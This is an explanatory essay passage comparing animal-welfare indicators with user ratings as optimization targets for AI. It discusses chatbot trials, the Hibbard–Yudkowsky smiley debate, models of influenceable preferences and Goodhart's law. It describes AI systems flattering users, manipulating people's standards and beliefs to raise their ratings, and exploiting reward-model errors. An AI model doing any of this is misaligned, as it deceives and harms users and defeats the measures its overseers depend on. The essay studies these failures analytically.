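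The questionnaires detected no lasting benefit from any of the warmth. People felt somewhat better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this effect also faded. At the end of the month, those who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the conversations may have kept them from a benefit they could have had from something else. The comparison with the one-session group is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

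The trial also found that the half dose of relationship-seeking was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the full dose put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 model was closer to the half dose than to the full one.

Questions can also help separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in animals. Researchers needed heart rate to judge whether a goat's ears reflected pleasure or just excitement. Kirk and colleagues had people mark on a grid how pleasant and how aroused they felt, separately. A mark on a grid is still an effect indicator and still needs validation, but the person making it knows which feeling the question is about. Participants could also object, using a button in every conversation to report harm, and at the end they described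 the month in their own words.

Researchers could check one of the participants' answers, and it was wrong. Among people whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, using a relationship-seeking version raised their ratings of whether it seemed to remember them by 13.2 points. Researchers can't check reported feelings in the same way, so this kind of error is harder to catch when people rate their own happiness.

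### A better memory of the same pain

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) describes a trial meant to improve what patients remembered of an unpleasant bowel examination. Repeat examinations can prevent deaths from cancer, and people with bad memories of the first one may not return. For a randomly chosen half of the 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was less painful than the rest of the procedure. The patients did not know which group they were in.

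During the examination, patients moved a marker on a screen to show how much pain they felt, and a prompt for a new rating appeared every 60 seconds. Once any sedation had worn off, they rated the total discomfort of the procedure. The researchers could therefore compare what patients remembered with the ratings they gave during the examination.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their worst or average pain. Worst pain averaged 8.0 out of 10 with the extra minutes and 8.1 without, and average pain was 3.5 and 3.7. The last three minutes were milder for the patients who had the longer procedure, at 1.7 compared with 2.5. These patients later remembered less discomfort overall, rating it 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9. When given a list of unpleasant experiences, 8.3 per cent of them ranked the colonoscopy as the worst, compared with 14.0 per cent of the others.

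The extra minutes could not remove any pain a patient had already felt, and at best they added none. They seem to have worked because people judge a past experience largely by its worst moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. In this trial, remembered discomfort had a correlation of only 0.10 with the length of the procedure, but 0.56 with average pain. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) had reported the same pattern in volunteers, who preferred a longer ordeal with cold water to a shorter one that lacked the milder ending.

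A better memory still has value, because people live with their memories. Redelmeier and colleagues also hoped that a less unpleasant memory would make patients more likely to return, but the evidence that it did is modest. Over about five years, 53 per cent of the patients who had the longer procedure returned, compared with 48 per cent of the others, and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history and findings.

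Paying doctors according to remembered discomfort would still reward the extra minutes as much as a drug that achieved the same half-point improvement by reducing the pain. Similarly, an AI optimizer that received one rating at the end of each conversation might do best by ending every conversation pleasantly, whatever had happened in the middle.

### The same feeling, a different number

Ratings can also change because people start to use the scale differently. People with serious illnesses often report being happier than healthy people expect. The most common explanation is that healthy people underestimate how well people adapt. But a patient who has spent months among people in worse condition may also have a new idea of what deserves a 7 out of 10, and in that case part of the difference comes from how the patient uses the scale.

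The equation for an effect indicator can show the problem if it has one extra term. Suppose that a person's rating *R* is

*R* = *a* + *λη* + *ε*

where *η* is how the person feels, *λ* is how strongly that feeling moves the rating, *ε* is error, and *a* is how generously the person uses the scale. If *λ* stays the same and the error is small, the change between a first and a second rating is

*R*₂ − *R*₁ = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) + *λ*(*η*₂ − *η*₁)

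If *a* goes up by one point, the rating goes up by one point even though the person feels exactly as before.

A randomized trial deals with part of this. If everybody becomes a harsher judge over four weeks, the shift cancels out when researchers compare the groups. But a shift caused by one of the treatments would remain in the comparison. A month with a charming AI may have raised people's standards for engagingness, in which case the fall in Kirk and colleagues' engagingness ratings would exaggerate the fall in enjoyment. Helpfulness ratings stayed roughly level, so participants probably did not change how they used the scales in general, but their standards for engagingness alone could still have moved.

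What people wanted beforehand affects their ratings too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 529 people in the analysis who got the AI, those who had preferred it reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than those who had preferred a human. But when a language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores for the two groups were almost identical.

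People who get what they chose may enjoy it more. They may also rate the same enjoyment higher to avoid admitting a bad choice. The ratings would fit both explanations even if nobody were distorting their answers to influence a government or a chatbot. A developer could raise the scores either by improving the AI's replies or by attracting users who already preferred AI.

### Flattery and advice

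Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 11 language models with answers from people. On average, the models' answers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. One set of questions used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a personal dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the writer in all of these posts, but the models' answers supported the writer in 51 per cent of them.

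The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of these, 1,605 people imagined being in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticized it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them.

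People who used the sycophantic chatbot to discuss a conflict of their own were 1.04 points more convinced that they had been in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, both on seven-point scales. Yet they trusted this chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers roughly 9 to 15 per cent higher. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received critical answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic ones.

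In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Many participants described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

The experiments are limited evidence about happiness because Cheng and colleagues measured participants' opinions of the AI, not how happy they were. They also compared approval with criticism and had no neutral condition, since participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. Nobody established who was to blame in the 800 real conflicts, so a person who became more certain was not necessarily mistaken. The imagined disputes are clearer on this point because the forum's readers had already judged the behaviour to be wrong, and the effect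 on people's certainty was larger in those disputes.

Even with these limits, the trial shows that users can rate an answer highly for qualities that do them no good. Some of the harm also falls on people who never rate the chatbot, such as the friend who does not get an apology. Stanford University (2026) reports that the same researchers have found ways to make models less sycophantic, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Developers can therefore avoid flattery, but they could expect lower ratings if they did.

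If people follow an AI's advice, that might seem better evidence that it helped them than if they compliment it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, which had also received some suggestions.

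On a five-point scale of how much the advice made them feel better, people who said they had followed it rated it about one point higher than people who had not. Their well-being had also improved more on established questionnaires. A company that surveyed only its own users would have called this a success. But people who had followed advice about a hobby reported the same advantage over those who had not. As a whole, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being straight after the conversation than people who had discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups.

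Luettgau and colleagues offer several explanations for the apparent benefit among followers. People already prepared to make a change may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Some may have reported both because they thought the researchers expected it. Following any advice may also do people good, in which case the hobby conversations worked just as well. The trial covered a single conversation with one model, and a filter removed harmful advice, so it provides little evidence about heavy use or newer systems.

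Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People who received personalized advice had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those who received impersonal advice, but no higher than the hobby group. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This reluctance offers some protection, but it would offer less against a system that had become good at giving reasons.

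### Influence by words alone

Most of the evidence against trusting ratings comes from other ratings. Redelmeier and colleagues could tell that patients' memories of pain were misleading because the patients had also reported their pain minute by minute, and Luettgau and colleagues put the same questions to a control group. Kirk and colleagues asked a few questions a week and found signs of the split between liking and wanting that researchers had shown in rats by interfering with their brains. Verbal reports are a large advantage for testing other indicators and for finding out that a test has gone wrong, and animal welfare scientists would be glad to have them.

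An AI optimizer could also influence those reports through conversation alone. Changing a horse's answer about its blanket requires changing the weather, the blanket or the training, but a person's answer may change after a compliment or a reminder that other people are worse off. In the equation for ratings, such remarks can raise *a* without changing *η*.

Words can also raise *η*. A friend who comforts someone after a funeral uses only words, and the comfort is real, so we shouldn't discount every improvement that an AI achieved by talking. An improvement should count if the words changed how the person felt, but not if they changed only how the person answered. Browning's validation procedure addresses the same problem for goats. Testing company as well as food made it unlikely that these conditions moved the goats' ears without changing how the goats felt. With people, anything an AI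 says might change their answers without changing how they feel, so testing one more condition rules out much less.

Even an honest, well-timed report would miss some harms. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) share Anderson and colleagues' distrust of ratings given in the moment. Their paper, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. A satisfaction survey would probably have recorded the productivity. Asking again after six months would help only if the doctors had noticed that they were losing expertise.

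People can say that a question misses what matters to them, which a horse cannot do. A patient asked about pain can explain that it mattered less than the wait for the results. A woman who gives a chatbot five stars can add that the conversation was pleasant but she had wanted an honest opinion about her marriage. A developer who gives the optimizer only the rating discards the more useful part of her answer.

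## Measuring a subject and changing it

An inspector who scores a pig farm barely changes how healthy or lame the pigs are. Someone whose job is to raise the score can improve the conditions, for example by giving the pigs more space. They can also change the pigs so that they feel better in the same conditions, or so that they feel as bad as before but show it less.

The equations for indicators show why these are hard to tell apart. To keep the signs simple, let *η* be how much a pig suffers instead of how well it fares. Let *x* be how crowded its pen is, and *Y* how many distress calls it makes in an hour. Leaving out errors and other causes,

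*η* = *γx*

*Y* = *λη* = *λγx*

where *γ* is how much crowding bothers the pig and *λ* is how readily it calls when it suffers. Halving the crowding halves the calls. Breeding pigs that mind crowding half as much (a lower *γ*) also halves the calls, and the pigs suffer half as much. Breeding pigs that call half as readily (a lower *λ*) halves the calls too, but the pigs suffer as much as ever. Anyone who knows only the crowding and the number of calls can work out *λγ*, but not which of the two has changed.

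Validation does not remove this problem. Researchers who show that calls track suffering have shown it only for the pigs they tested, and a breeder may later produce pigs whose calls no longer do. Assessors seldom have to worry about this, because their visits do not affect which pigs are born. Farmers and breeders do affect which pigs are born, and they have long changed their animals as well as their barns.

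### Hens that cannot see

According to the *Opinion on the welfare implications of breeding and breeding technologies* by FAWC, a committee that advised the British government, people first selected farm animals for docility and productivity. Breeders have actively selected for traits such as robustness, health and bone strength only since the 1970s and 1980s. *Is there a role for breeding for welfare improvement?* argues for going further, because many farmers cannot afford the known solutions to some welfare problems, and because breeding produces permanent changes that build up over generations. It also acknowledges that breeding for a narrow range of profitable traits made some problems worse, especially in dairy cows and broilers.

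The most debated proposal is to use blind hens in egg production. In large flocks, hens peck out one another's feathers and sometimes kill and eat each other. In 1985 Ali and Cheng studied hens that a natural mutation had made blind from hatching. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that these hens laid more eggs than sighted ones, ate less, and had less damage to their feathers and combs. Physiological measures showed no difference in stress. Ali and Cheng thought blind hens could have a place in egg production. No commercial breeder had taken up the idea, but philosophers have argued about it since 1999.

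The philosopher Paul Thompson argues that most people would think it wrong to breed blind hens for this purpose. That is awkward for anyone who believes that only feelings matter in how we treat animals, because they seem bound to prefer blind hens if those hens feel better. John Webster, who edited a handbook on farm animal welfare, concludes that feelings cannot be all that matters. He thinks people should also respect an animal's telos, its basic biological and psychological nature.

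Sandøe and colleagues first reply that blind hens probably do not feel better. Members of the same team had studied other lines of blind chickens and found that the chicks had trouble finding and eating food. From two weeks of age they weighed less than sighted chicks. In one experiment nearly 30 per cent of chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4 per cent of sighted chicks, although an earlier experiment found no significant difference in deaths. The blind birds stayed farther from the flock and were less likely to do the same things at the same time as the others. Some walked in circles or pecked at the air. Hens blind from hatching spent 8.2 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21.2 per cent for sighted adults, so the blind hens may also have missed something they would have enjoyed.

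Two features of the 1985 study help explain why its results looked so favourable. Its sighted hens had been pecked heavily, which made the blind hens look better by comparison. Blindness was almost certain to improve a flock's feathers, because a hen that cannot see has trouble aiming her pecks at them. The study also covered the birds only from 20 to 28 weeks of age, so it could not have recorded harm such as chicks starving in their first fortnight.

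A critic could answer that this is luck, and that some other change might make animals happier by taking an ability away. Sandøe and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that those who objected would then bear the burden of proof, as long as the change did not prevent something better, such as improved housing. They also find that the rival theories give weaker grounds for objecting than one might expect. Bernard Rollin, who made the idea of telos prominent, sees nothing wrong with changing an animal's nature if the animal becomes happier and nobody else is harmed. Under theories of animal rights, blinding a sighted hen would be wrong because she would lose her sight, but this objection does not apply to a hen blind from conception.

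This last argument does little to defend an AI optimizer, because the system would act on people who already exist and have abilities, attachments and standards. Talking someone out of an ambition, for example, is more like blinding a sighted hen than breeding a blind one.

In the same debate, whether removing a preference harms an animal depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, the removal does no harm, because an animal cannot be frustrated over something it does not want. If it consists of pleasant experiences, the animal loses the pleasure of satisfying that preference. A system that measured the share of a person's wishes that came true could therefore score highly by leaving the person with very few wishes.

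### Calm animals and stoics

Breeding for temperament is already normal practice. D'Eath, Conington and colleagues (2010) give several examples in *Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals*. Irish breeders of Limousin cattle score each animal from 1 (aggressive) to 10 (docile) by how it behaves when a handler tries to move it into a corner and hold it there. Danish mink farmers select against fur chewing, and Dutch mink farmers select against tail biting and stereotypies (repetitive movements such as pacing).

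D'Eath and colleagues broadly favour such breeding but name two dangers. Selecting against one behaviour might produce "zombies", animals that hardly react to anything, and selecting against signs of poor welfare might produce "stoics", which suffer without showing it. A stoic has a low *λ* in the equations above.

Easy measures can also mislead breeders in more ordinary ways. Cattle that leave a handling pen slowly may be lame rather than calm. Pigs with few scratches a day after meeting unfamiliar pigs may have blunt teeth rather than a peaceful temperament. D'Eath and colleagues recommend checking repeatedly, as breeding progresses, that the easy measure still tracks the trait breeders want. Where breeders select by genetic markers, they advise measuring the animals' actual behaviour again every two or three generations. To avoid producing stoics, breeders should use other measures of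 the underlying problem. D'Eath and colleagues say that cases where no other measure exists "remain troubling".

Some selective breeding very probably reduces suffering. Muir and Craig kept laying hens in groups without trimming their beaks and bred from whole groups that survived longest and laid most, which eventually produced hens that did not need trimming. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* (2017) reports that selecting hens by group led to less feather pecking and cannibalism, better plumage and less fearful behaviour. Wounds are visible however readily a hen shows pain, so a drop in wounds is a real improvement. However, many birds died during the selection process.

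The mink are harder to judge. A mink bred not to pace may be more comfortable, or it may be just as frustrated in the same small cage. Selective breeding has removed the behaviour that served as evidence of frustration.

Hormones do not settle such cases, because breeding changes them too. The 2017 review describes silver foxes that Russian scientists bred for tameness. By the 45th generation, the foxes' resting cortisol had fallen to about a third of its earlier level and their cortisol under stress to about a fifth. They may well have been less afraid, but inferring this from their cortisol assumes that a frightened tame fox releases as much of it as a frightened ordinary fox. That assumption is risky, because in one experiment rats bred for low anxiety released more stress hormone than rats bred for high anxiety. Weak hormone responses can also do harm, since these hormones help animals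 survive heat, infection and the first days of life.

### Barns that adjust themselves

Automated farm systems resemble an AI optimizer more than breeding does, because they measure animals continuously and can act on the results within minutes. Their makers call the approach precision livestock farming. In *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*, Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues (2026) reviewed 144 studies of physiological measures and the technology for collecting them. The most common measures were body surface temperature, heart rate and breathing rate, which cameras and wearable sensors can record without disturbing the animal. The researchers describe precision livestock farming mainly as an aid to human decisions.

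Earlier systems already went a little beyond advice. *AI for One Welfare* reports that most of them monitored and optimized the animals' surroundings, production and health. It also considers that some future barns might run without people, as a "better wilderness" where AI looks after the animals.

A system that turned on fans when pigs grew hot would raise its score by improving their conditions, because it would have no way to make the pigs stoical. It would be safe only because it could do so little. If the same software could also choose which sows to breed from, or add a sedative to the drinking water, calm pigs might be easier to produce than comfortable ones, and the temperature and heart-rate readings could look excellent even if the pigs were uncomfortable.

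Measurement errors can also push a farm towards changing its animals. *AI for One Welfare* includes a small test in which GPT-4o judged from photographs whether parts of a cow were clean. Under the best conditions, it judged 71 per cent of hind legs correctly. It identified all the dirty legs but called many clean ones dirty, possibly in part because it mistook brown markings for dirt. If a farmer bred from the cows with the best scores, the herd might become paler without becoming cleaner.

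At present, a person usually checks the measurement before acting on the animal, and can notice such mistakes. But the paper warns that owners who trust automatic monitoring may spend less time looking at their animals. Developers may also make a system ignore some problems to keep the number of alarms manageable. They would then be reducing *λ* in the software without changing the animals.

### Rewarding a machine for human smiles

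The same issue arose early in debates about advanced AI. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving very intelligent machines an "unconditional love for all humans". He thought that laws for robots would fail because a clever machine would look for loopholes, and that it would be better to give machines the right emotions. Under his proposal, engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as a source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done.

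Hibbard's plan was more careful than its critics sometimes suggest. The machines would also predict people's future happiness and give weight to measures such as health and wealth. Hibbard warned against reducing these to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He thought a mother's love for each of her children was a better model.

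Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the plan as an example of technical failure in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008; a draft circulated earlier). He asked whether a recognition system trained on smiling people would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way. If so, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

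Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called it a contradiction that the machine in the story is intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy yet cannot tell a smiley from a human face. Even simple neural networks could learn that difference, and face recognition systems were already picking out individuals in surveillance video.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easier than knowing which of them should count. A machine might distinguish a microscopic smiley from a human face and still class both as smiles. Its training pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats would not rule this out, because none showed a microscopic smiley. People reject the smiley at once because they know what they wanted the machine for, which the pictures don't show.

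Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, since better vision would not tell a machine where its designers wanted the boundary. But this is still a problem of recognition, which a designer could hope to solve with better examples. Towards the end of the essay, Yudkowsky raises a problem that better examples would not solve. Suppose the machine has learned exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can fix their faces in a permanent smile.

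By 2008, Hibbard's proposed goal was people's "long-term life satisfaction", which is harder to fake than a smile. In September 2012, Hibbard admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that a machine with this goal would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. Hibbard credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who had already described the general problem, and added that this error made the argument over smiley faces moot.

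A person with a wired smile shows happiness without feeling it, whereas a stoic pig hides what it feels. A system that could measure feelings directly would detect the difference between the smile and the feeling. But a person whom the machine has made easy to satisfy may really be satisfied, and that satisfaction would pass any test of whether it was genuine. Even a perfectly validated measure of happiness would therefore leave Hibbard's 2012 problem unsolved.

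### Scoring the future by present values

Hibbard offered a remedy in the same year. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* divides the work between two AI systems. The first only learns, by watching people and their surroundings while separate AI systems of roughly human ability talk to people to give it something to observe. It then produces a model of the world that includes every person and what they value. The second system takes over and acts.

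To judge a possible future, the second system could consult its model of each person as that person would be in that future. This would give it a reason to change people, since contented future selves would hand out high marks. Hibbard therefore has it consult a model of the person as they are at the start. The modelled person explores a simulation of the future, looks and listens, and rates it between 0 and 1. In simplified notation, the system gives a future *F* the score

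*U*(*F*) = [*f*(*v*₁(*F*)) + *f*(*v*₂(*F*)) + … + *f*(*v*ₙ(*F*))] / *n*

where *v*₁(*F*) is the rating that the first person's present self gives, and so on for all *n* people. The function *f* rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so helping someone with a low rating adds more than helping someone with a high one. The *n* people are those who were alive when the second system started. Without this rule, the system could gain by creating new people who were easy to please.

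Hibbard proved that the learning system would report its model accurately and do nothing else, but had no such proof for the system that acts. The modelled person visits the future without living in it, which is a weakness because people can be poor judges of lives they have not led.

Hibbard also saw that people change and new people are born, and suggested that the system should probably relearn everyone's values from time to time, though this carried its own risks. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) looks back on the design and treats regular relearning as part of it, possibly at every step. For Hibbard, it remained "an interesting question" how people today would rate a future in which their own values had changed.

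An example with invented numbers shows what the remedy achieves. Nadia rents a damp flat, and an AI system must raise her satisfaction with it. She rates the flat at 5 + *q* − *s*, where *q* is the flat's quality and *s* is her standard, both from 0 to 10. At the start *q* is 4 and *s* is 6, so her rating is 3. The system can get the landlord to repair the damp, which raises *q* to 6, or persuade her over several weeks that she expects too much, which lowers *s* to 3.

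| What the AI does (invented numbers) | Quality of the flat | Nadia's standard afterwards | Rating by her earlier standard | Rating by her later standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Gets the damp repaired | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Persuades her to expect less | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

By Nadia's earlier standard, repairing the damp scores 5 and persuasion scores 3. By her later standard, the repair still scores 5, but persuasion scores 6. A system rewarded according to next month's ratings will choose persuasion, while one that follows Hibbard's rule will have the damp repaired.

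Persuasion scores higher than repair only because Nadia rates the two results by different standards. If she judged the repaired flat by her lowered standard, she would give it 8, more than the 6 she gives the damp one. She would rate the repaired flat higher under any single standard, high or low.

We can't tell from the numbers what happened to Nadia's feelings. She may have stopped complaining while the damp bothers her as much as ever. Or she may really mind it less, in which case the persuasion improved her experience, but the improvement doesn't count under Hibbard's rule when it is applied with her old standard. That seems right for a flat that somebody could repair, but less so for a man with permanent ringing in his ears, whose therapist can do little except help him mind it less.

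### Changes people are right to make

Nadia's case is simple because her standard only rises and falls. People also come to want different things, and then no single standard can determine whether they are better off. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly without guilt. Alice would end up content, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

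Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a cognitive state, *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change *θ*, and *θ* determines how the person rates those actions. A designer must therefore decide which *θ* to use when rating the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find a fault in each.

Scoring each moment by how the person rates it at the time rewards manipulation. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time an AI shows him one, he rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After three, the total is +100, so an AI that can look that far ahead will always convert him.

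Making the AI more short-sighted would protect Bob but would not work in general. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead has more incentive to avoid it.

Between relearnings, Hibbard's rule judges everything by the person's initial state, so the AI avoids converting Bob to a belief in conspiracies. But if Bob already believes in them when the AI starts, it will keep him a believer and try to win him back if he begins to doubt. Relearning may not help, because Bob, still a believer, will again say that he wants more conspiracies. Another of their characters, Charlie, at first approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, so his therapy chatbot encourages them.

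Judging an AI by a person's initial values can even reward it for changing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, although he does not expect it to make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into a poet's life, which he would hate once he was living it. Hibbard's rule removes the reward for changing someone's values to get a better score, but it does not stop an AI from changing them while pursuing something else.

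*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that if many people use systems built around one fixed set of values, the systems may also keep society attached to values it would otherwise have abandoned.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that there is a stable set of preferences to protect. Hunger, age, habit and company all change what people want. Even the wording of a question can change it. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Much of this influence is welcome, as when schools teach fairness or health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran would therefore limit an AI's influence on preferences rather than abolish it. Among other things, people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should not come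 from manipulation.

To apply such limits, a developer has to know why somebody changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. An AI should give more weight to their later answers if they have thought harder about the questions, but use methods that tolerate noise if the answers merely vary at random. With the wrong approach, it would either discard a considered opinion or mistake a passing mood for one.

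The ratings alone do not show the reason. A child who hates piano lessons at first and is later glad of them could produce the same numbers as Bob. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that the same influence can look desirable under a different story with the same mathematics. Whether the influence was teaching or manipulation depends on facts the model leaves out.

Their most cautious proposal allows an option only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. The AI then chooses an allowed option that no other allowed option beats. This works well in Nadia's case. The repair raises her rating from 3 to 5 by her high standard and from 6 to 8 by her low one. Persuasion changes neither rating, because the flat stays the same, so the rule selects the repair. In Bob's case the rule permits only leaving him alone. It could also forbid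 useful therapy, if the Charlie who approves of his unhealthy thoughts would object to losing them. Carroll and colleagues do not want to rule out all influence, since tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to influence people. They take some hope from how people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

People often ask for someone's consent before changing them. A patient who starts therapy for a fear of flying has agreed to have that fear changed. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly express a person's wishes about their own future wishes, and they suggest adding a way to do so. Breeders cannot get a hen's consent, because she cannot answer and does not exist until after they have made their choice.

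Consent is worth less when the AI has already influenced the person who gives it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people more likely to want AI companionship in future, so their agreement to a second month would have resulted partly from the first month. Nadia could reasonably agree to let a system help her worry less about her flat, but she would need to agree before it had spent several weeks telling her that she expects too much.

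## Indicators tested in studies and indicators used as targets

The researchers who linked goats' ear positions with their feelings observed the animals in four fairly ordinary situations. Someone who uses an indicator as a target might instead search thousands of situations for the best score, and end up with ones that are unusual because they score so well. The indicator may track welfare less closely in those situations, or not at all, even if the original study contained no mistakes.

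### Choosing the highest scores

Suppose a charity scores many farms so that it can recommend the ones where animals fare best. Each farm's score is

*M* = *W* + *E*

where *W* is how far the animals' welfare is above or below average, and *E* is the error in the score. Suppose also that welfare and error are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero with the same variance. The average welfare on farms with a score of *M* is then

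*M* × var(*W*) / [var(*W*) + var(*E*)] = *M* / 2

So on farms that score 4 units above average, the animals' welfare is on average only 2 units above. The other 2 units are luck, such as an inspector visiting on a good day. Lucky and unlucky errors cancel out across all farms, but not among the top farms, because luck helped them get there.

The charity still benefits from choosing farms with high scores, though only half as much as the scores suggest. It could do much worse if very large errors were more common than in a bell curve. Suppose that one farm in 1,000 keeps its barn so dark that inspectors overlook most injuries, which adds 10 units to its score without improving its animals' welfare. In the table, welfare and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 1.

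| Charity recommends only farms scoring above | Average welfare, no dark barns | Average welfare, one dark barn in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

With the dark barns included, being stricter helps at first. But about 99 per cent of the farms scoring above 6 have dark barns, and their animals fare no better than average. A validation study would probably miss this, because the dark barns lower the overall correlation between score and welfare only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a study of 200 farms would have about a four-in-five chance of including none of them.

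A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied selection on a score that consists of a true value plus an independent error. They proved that as selection becomes stricter, the selected cases end up no better than average if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. If the error has a light tail, as in a bell curve, and the true value has no upper limit, the selected cases keep getting better.

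Selecting for high scores on a measure can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the measure's errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, high scores can become negatively correlated with the goal. By its calculation, even a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 may not be safe for selecting a group smaller than about the top 14 per cent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the outcome benign if strong optimization still advances the goal, weak if the optimization becomes useless, and strong if it makes things worse.

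So it matters which kind of error real measures have. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, AI systems that predict how people would rate a reply and are used to train other models. The scores these models gave to thousands of pieces of text mostly looked light-tailed. That is somewhat reassuring, but the proof that light tails lead to good results assumes that error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption. They found that dependence makes no essential difference when the true value and the error are both light-tailed, but they also constructed a case with heavy-tailed error in which a system optimizes too far.

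Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from how it behaved before training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this does not guarantee good results if the error in the model's scores is heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost exactly as before but, on rare occasions, give a reply with an enormous score. This would raise its average score a great deal while the penalty stayed small.

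### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and proxy failure is another name for much the same problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

When the charity had only ordinary errors to deal with, it encountered regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with every inexact measure.

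In extremal Goodhart, the extreme scores come from conditions where the usual relationship between the indicator and what it stands for no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Similarly, hens that sit quietly may usually be comfortable, but the stillest hens in a barn may be too ill to move. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimization and then fail under strong optimization.

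Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Breeding pigs that suffer in silence would be another example.

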